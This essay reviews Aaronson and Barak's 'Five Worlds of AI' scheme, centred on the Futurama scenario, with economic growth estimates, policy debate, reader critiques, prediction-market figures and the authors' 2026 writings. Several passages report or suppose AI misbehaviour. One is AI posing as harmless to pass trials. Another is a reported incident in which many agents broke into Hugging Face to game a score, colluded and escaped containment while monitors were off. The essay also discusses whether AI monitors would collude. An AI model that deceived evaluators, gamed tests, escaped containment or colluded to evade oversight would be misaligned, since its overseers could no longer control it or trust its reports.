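Doubling times make growth rates easier to compare. If GDP grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

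| Growth per year | Doubling time | Where such growth has occurred or might occur |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | 93 years | Western incomes per person early in the industrial revolution |
| 2% | 35 years | US GDP per person over the past 150 years |
| 3% | 23 years | Total US GDP, roughly |
| 7% | 10 years | Japan after the Second World War |
| 30% | 2.6 years | "Explosive growth" driven by AI |

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth vary widely, as Potlogea and Ho (2025) describe in *AI and explosive growth redux*. Some researchers find growth above 30% a year plausible, while the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years. Acemoglu's forecast fits AI-Fizzle, and growth of 30% would point to one of the superintelligent worlds. Futurama should fall in between.

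The test works badly at the lower end of Futurama's range. Barak notes in his essay that growth in American GDP per person stayed at about 2% a year through electrification, the internal combustion engine, computers and the internet. Futurama only has to match the information revolution, so it could arrive without visibly changing the growth rate. Barak does believe that a change as large as the industrial revolution would show up in GDP.

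Barak's essay also gives a rough idea of how fast Futurama could grow. Fully automating a share x of the economy multiplies GDP by at most 1/(1 − x). For software, which is about 2% of the economy, the gain is only about 2%. For cognitive work, which he puts at 30% or more, the gain is a little over 40%, or roughly 3.5% a year if the automation takes a decade. Added to the usual 2% annual growth, that would double GDP in about 13 years. For growth to reach 30% a year, AI would also have to make the rest of the economy far more productive, for example through new discoveries.

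Actual effects are tiny by comparison. Using the Federal Reserve's economic model, Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small mainly because most of the equipment is imported. These are increases in the level of GDP, not in its yearly growth, and they come from spending on AI rather than from anything AI does. Companies could spend just as much on an AI that fizzled. Furman also sees some signs of higher productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large". He told Feng that he expects labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, so that productivity would double in 28 years instead of 47. That would make people much richer over a lifetime, but it is far from explosive growth.

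Even perfect GDP figures would not show who controls AI or who gets the money, so they cannot distinguish Futurama from AI-Dystopia. They also would not help anyone foresee an attack by AIs that had posed as tools and made everyone richer for ten years. The economist Phil Trammell raises a technical problem on Epoch AI's podcast, saying that "real GDP is not a quantity". Statisticians calculate it from changes in the output of different goods, weighted by price, and it becomes harder to interpret when many of the goods are new.

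### Which policies suit Futurama?

In Futurama, Aaronson and Barak want regulation to ensure that AI does more good than harm and to keep the world from sliding into AI-Dystopia. They favour antitrust and open-science rules to prevent a few companies or governments from gaining all the power. They would generally rather spread AI development widely than restrict it, though AI might still have to go through trials before mass deployment, as drugs do. They would put most of the effort against criminals and hostile states into defence, such as using AI to detect misinformation or protect computers from hackers. Their model is cryptography, which most academic experts think ordinary citizens should have even though it is also useful to criminals. They would accept some limits or delays on releasing AI systems, like those researchers already observe when they find a security flaw.

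A commenter called Jisk, who was sure that superintelligence was coming, thought this advice would be "catastrophic". Jisk argued that antitrust and open science would leave many developers closely matched, each tempted to skip safety checks to get ahead. Aaronson agreed that different beliefs about AI can justify opposite policies. Because experts did not agree on where AI was heading, he wanted the world to regulate slowly and cautiously, learn more and avoid immediate harms. But Jisk's worry about races looks well founded, because developers keep advancing while regulators learn. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Less than two months later, METR published an estimate that his own company had doubled its pace.

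Barak expected economics to settle the matter anyway. Politicians would speed up AI where it made their countries more competitive and stop it where it threatened jobs or entrenched interests.

Aaronson and Barak also argue that one might focus on the milder worlds "for methodological reasons alone", however likely Paperclipalypse is. If almost anyone with a few billion dollars could soon build a world-destroying AI, ordinary regulation could delay Paperclipalypse by a few years at most. Only a worldwide ban backed by military force might prevent it. It makes sense to choose problems where work can change the outcome, but in this argument a few years count for almost nothing. A commenter named Bruno called them "a gigantic win", and asked readers to imagine a terminally ill patient who learns they have a few extra years, or children who get time to grow up. A simple calculation supports Bruno's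 view. Even if the chance of Paperclipalypse is only 5%, delaying it by three years would give a population of eight billion an expected 1.2 billion extra years of life. Researchers might also use the time to find a way of preventing it.

The options are also no longer limited to weak rules and a military ban. Pachocki has proposed that AI companies adopt "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but warns that pretraining loss does not capture what models learn in later training. Such an agreement is conceivable while only a few companies can build the strongest models. It would be much harder to reach in the world Aaronson and Barak imagined, where almost anyone can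 build them. The openness they recommend for Futurama would bring that world closer. Trials before deployment are a safer choice because they make sense in every world where AI is powerful, but an AI that was only pretending to be a tool would presumably pass them.

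## How have readers, forecasters and the authors judged Futurama?

Some readers, such as Aspden, ruled Futurama out. Others made the more basic objection that five worlds are the wrong way to divide up the future.

### Objections to the five worlds

Daniel Paleka thought that Aaronson and Barak had classified outcomes instead of the circumstances that lead to them. He argued that two futures differing only "in a single decision made by a single human somewhere" could belong to different worlds, though the worlds look well separated because the five examples are far apart. He added that the labels do not help anyone decide what to do, since they describe how things end. Neither Aaronson nor Barak replied to his criticism.

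Futurama and AI-Dystopia illustrate the problem because they share nearly all their technology. If two countries had identical AI systems, but a court in one of them forbade the government to search everybody's messages, that ruling could account for most of the difference between Futurama and AI-Dystopia. Still, Paleka goes too far in calling the labels useless for decisions. Someone can support antitrust rules to avoid AI-Dystopia without knowing which world is coming.

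Barak later made a list of the kind Paleka seems to have wanted. His essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) groups bad futures largely by cause. People might use AI for catastrophic attacks, AI might escape human control, a few people might seize power, or authoritarian countries might come to dominate democracies. In the last group, the "hot mess", many smaller failures add up. Barak guesses that this is the most likely kind of bad future. Sorting by cause matters because the remedies conflict. For example, restricting access to powerful models might stop an attacker but help a small group take over. The 2023 scheme would place several of these futures under AI-Dystopia, which hides the need to choose between their remedies.

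A commenter called jonathan treated the worlds as stages. AI's abilities would go from low to medium to high unless people decided to stop, and the medium and high stages would each have a good and a bad version. On this view, Futurama is only the good version of the middle stage. Research might get stuck there for a while, but jonathan saw no reason to expect a permanent obstacle and so cared mainly about how the final stage turned out. Aaronson and Barak did not answer this either, though they had said in the post that humanity could move between worlds.

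Another commenter, Nikola, pointed out that the physicist Max Tegmark had already described twelve AI futures in the book *Life 3.0*. They give jonathan some support, because in several of them something drastic has to prevent superintelligence, such as a surveillance state or a return to life without modern technology. The closest to Futurama is Tegmark's "enslaved god", a superintelligence that people confine and use for good or ill. It resembles the obedient superintelligence in Barak's "Machines of Faithful Obedience", which is probably the best reply to jonathan, though it is less clear whether civilization would still be recognizable.

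Malcolm S missed a future that changes life dramatically but is such a mixture of good and bad that people disagree about whether it is an improvement. The example was *The Age of Em*, in which the economist Robin Hanson describes a society of human minds copied onto computers. Aaronson answered that the post already allows for disagreement between Futurama and AI-Dystopia. Malcolm S replied that this covers only moderate change, and put the five worlds on a grid:

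| World | Size of change (0 to 2) | Goodness of change (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 0 | 0 |
| Futurama | 1 | +1 |
| AI-Dystopia | 1 | −1 |
| Singularia | 2 | +2 |
| Paperclipalypse | 2 | −2 |

No world sits at (2, 0) on the grid, which Malcolm S believed Hanson would consider much more likely than either extreme. Aaronson did not respond to the grid, but he came close to conceding this gap in his February 2024 talk. He said that a change as large as that of the last 20,000 years might be incredibly good, incredibly bad, "or both depending on who you ask", but he did not add a sixth world for that last possibility.

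A commenter named fred raised a problem with Futurama itself. If AI served people faithfully and gave them free food and healthcare, they might stop learning anything difficult and let it make every important decision, much as wolves became chihuahuas. From the dogs' point of view, fred wrote, this was a success, because they had got a much smarter species to look after their interests. Aaronson said the remark "wins the thread" and pictured a future AI master setting him complexity problems of just the right difficulty. Little in the description of Futurama rules this out. AI would still be a tool, poverty would fall and nobody would be oppressed, so whether the result was good would depend on how much one minds being so dependent on AI.

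The best-known readers raised weaker objections. Aaronson could fit Preskill's cyborgs into the existing worlds, and Yudkowsky's argument with Barak was about why a superintelligence might destroy us.

Daniel Reeves called the post "a huge contribution to the debate" and expected Futurama rather than AI-Dystopia if civilization recognizably continued, though he thought this almost impossible to predict. He could not get his probability of Paperclipalypse much below 5% or 10%. Eduardo Uchoa liked the scheme but thought it "very naive" to expect Futurama without strong regulation. A later reader considered the post important for its time because it laid out the extreme cases more clearly. New Scientist covered it in 2023 under a headline about five scenarios "from utopia to extinction", though Futurama is neither a utopia nor an extinction scenario.

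### The forecasts

Dan S, who worked with the forecasting site Metaculus, suggested in the thread that Aaronson, Barak and Moshkovitz, or some other small group, vote at a fixed date to decide which world had come about, and that the site's users try to predict the result. Barak replied that if civilization did not recognizably continue, he didn't "hold high hopes for Metaculus' survival". Aaronson said he would probably decline.

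Metaculus opened the question *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* in January 2024, to be resolved at the start of 2050. Eight days later, it came up on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Scene Wiki's *Boaz Barak*, an index of the blog, quotes a description of the question as "an experiment courtesy of Metaculus, Scott Aaronson, and Boaz Barak", so Aaronson and Barak may have had some part in it.

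Manifold, where people bet with a play currency called mana, has two markets on the same question, both running until 2150. The table's May 2025 figures come from *Which AI future will we get?* and its December 2025 figures from *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*. The July figures are the combined forecast of 230 Metaculus users.

| World | By 2050 (July 2025) | By 2150 (May 2025) | By 2150 (December 2025) |
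|---|---|---|---|
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 19% | 38% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 30% | 7% |
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 6% | 10% |

Futurama comes first in two columns and a close second in the other, but its probability is below 50% in all three. The figures also imply probabilities for the questions in the decision tree. The forecasts agree fairly closely on whether civilization will recognizably continue if AI does not fizzle, with a 59% chance on Metaculus and 48% and 50% in the two Manifold markets. They disagree much more about whether the result will be good. If civilization continues, the chance of Futurama rather than AI-Dystopia is 52% on Metaculus and 80% in both Manifold markets.

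By October 2025, the Metaculus question had 245 forecasters, and Futurama had risen to 29.9%. AI-Dystopia had also risen, to 26.3%, so the odds between the two had barely changed. Forecasters had become more confident that civilization would stay recognizable, but their view of whether people would like the result had hardly changed. All of these figures predate the break-in at Hugging Face and the mathematical results of autumn 2026.

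If Futurama is only a stage, as jonathan argued, it should be less likely in 2150 than in 2050, but the Manifold figures are higher. They are probably weak evidence that Futurama would last, because different people made the forecasts under different rules. One Manifold trader thought Futurama "way overrated" for much the same reason as jonathan, since it would require everyone to stop pushing towards superintelligence. The trader considered AI-Dystopia more stable because a dictatorship could have an AI keep it in power forever.

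Manifold's short label for Futurama, that AI "produces great advances but our civilization recognizably continues", leaves out the condition that AI stays a tool. It also overlaps with the label for AI-Dystopia, because AI might produce both great advances and great harm. The creator of the May market calls it as much an opinion poll as a prediction market, and plans to use the market's own probabilities as a guide when resolving it. Moderators in 2150 will decide how the December market resolves.

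Traders also gain almost nothing by being right. Someone who was certain of Futurama in December 2025 could buy at 36% and multiply the stake by about 2.8, but only after 124 years, a return of roughly 0.8% a year. Nobody would be alive to collect on a winning bet on Paperclipalypse. When one user asked why anyone would bet, another answered that a trader might expect the perceived probability to rise, which is a bet on opinion. Trading volume is also low. The December market's total was 9,931 mana, about ten times what Manifold gives a newcomer, and one purchase accounted for 2,000 of it.

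The probability of Paperclipalypse was 30% in one market and 7% in the other, with seven months between the two figures. Even over that interval, the gap would be hard to explain if traders had serious money at stake. One trader noted that the two markets were duplicates, "if anyone cares about arbitrage in 120 years".

### What Aaronson and Barak have written since

When a commenter asked Aaronson in 2023 whether he preferred Futurama or Singularia, he asked if he could visit both before choosing. After some MIT students asked him for an optimistic vision of the future, he described something close to Singularia in *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, published by early March 2026. In it, a superintelligence shares human values and works like a God who finally answers prayers. It provides for everyone's needs and leaves people free to do as they like, except to harm each other, restrict each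 other's freedom or build a bad AI that could overthrow it. Aaronson thought that something would be lost if nobody needed people to advance civilization, but he would still accept this future "in a heartbeat given the realistic alternatives on offer".

"Five Worlds of AI" (2023) describes the AIs of Singularia leading us to utopia, and its decision tree counts that as good. But in *All Watched Over* (2026), Barak calls the image of humanity cradled by a loving AI that of "an AI benevolent dictator". He is blunter in his July essay on how AI might go wrong, where he writes that a future under the control of AI, or of a few unelected people, is not a good one "even if we are materially well off", and that AI should serve humanity and not lead it. If Aaronson and Barak had agreed to vote on how things turned out, they might have disagreed about whether Singularia was a good outcome.

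The good future in Barak's essay is much closer to Futurama. AI cures diseases, the working week gets shorter, universities teach for the sake of learning, and people find new ways to take part in democracy. He thinks this golden age is quite possible but worries about how to get there. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he writes that AI's abilities are growing exponentially and that alignment is improving, but not fast enough for the higher stakes. He thinks the worst news is that governments and other institutions are not preparing. He calls this perhaps the best argument for a pause in AI development, but he considers a pause impractical and doubts that governments would use the time well.

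Barak's main example of what could go wrong is a US tax agency whose leaders have replaced its staff with AI and order investigations of their political enemies (*Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, 2026). No AI agent leaks or refuses. An agent might not even know that anything was wrong, because it sees only its own task, whereas a human official also reads the news. Barak thinks current models could already do much of this work, or nearly. If so, Futurama could turn into AI-Dystopia with little or no further technical progress.

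Barak opposes trying to prevent this by building AI that refuses such orders, because an AI that decides for itself when to expose its government has more autonomy than he wants to give it. He would instead use AI to monitor governments. An AI monitor can read a huge number of documents, and its operators can erase its memory afterwards, so it could see secrets that no human inspector could. Courts, legislators, journalists and ordinary citizens would need access to strong models too. This plan addresses the worry about obedience better than AI that refuses orders would, but it depends on governments agreeing to be monitored.

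Aaronson and Barak reacted differently when this became a practical question. In early 2026 OpenAI, where Barak works, agreed to supply models to the US Department of War. Barak welcomed the contract's ban on domestic mass surveillance, though he wrote that the real test would be the safeguards. Aaronson, who had left OpenAI long before, told a panel in Texas that the company had apparently accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and left it to others to decide what that allowed.

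Barak was calmer about AI escaping control. In the July essay he writes that current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that their failures are related to the task. They may cut corners or ignore common-sense limits, but they mostly do not secretly pursue an unrelated goal, so people can use one AI to monitor another. He published this on 13 July, the day Hugging Face cut off the agents that had broken into it. The agents fit his description in that they were trying to get a passing score, and Aaronson noted in August that they had no "strange goals of their own devising". But Barak's case for AI monitors also assumes that AIs with different instructions will not collude, and hundreds of agents with separate tasks had just worked together. OpenAI had left its monitors off, so the incident did not test whether a monitor would have colluded with the agents.

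By September, Aaronson was much more alarmed. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he writes that "the Singularity has already started; it's just wildly unevenly distributed". He argues that twenty years earlier, even sceptics would have agreed that it was time to panic once AI agents escaped containment and solved one of the Millennium Problems, mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes. Both had now happened. He also concedes that Yudkowsky was right about what the greatest challenge of our lifetimes would be.

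Aaronson does not mention the five worlds there, and the Singularity is not the same as Singularia, since runaway progress could also end in Paperclipalypse. It might even be compatible with Futurama. In the 2023 thread he had counted agriculture and steam engines as singularities, because each created a world with totally different limits. Steam engines belong to the industrial revolution, which is one of the models for Futurama. But in 2026 he also wrote of a "coming machine god", which is hard to picture as a tool. He still thought it was enormously uncertain whether people would manage to direct AI's power towards human flourishing.

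Mathematicians do not seem to be getting used to AI as easily as people in Futurama do. Aaronson's 13-year-old daughter joked that she had maybe two weeks left to become a mathematician. He no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem, and he has no idea what to tell his graduate students about careers.

Barak had written about the same subject in August, in *Math after AI* (2026). He admits to both excitement and grief, but he thinks mathematics without AI is not viable as an academic field, and notes that chess is thriving even though computers play it better than people. He expects AI to compress its discoveries into abstractions that people can understand, even if they don't follow every step of a proof. He wants humans to "keep control of their destiny", which he thinks would require more education.

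Aaronson has moved towards him on this. In the talk about 2050, he had suggested that people whose work AI made unnecessary should perhaps get over themselves. By August 2026 he was asking whether he would want a solution to P versus NP if it meant the end of mathematics as a human practice. In September he endorsed an open letter in which 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, defended the values of their community. He wants human understanding to stay at the centre of research for as long as people can keep it there, partly because he does not trust AI to be aligned.
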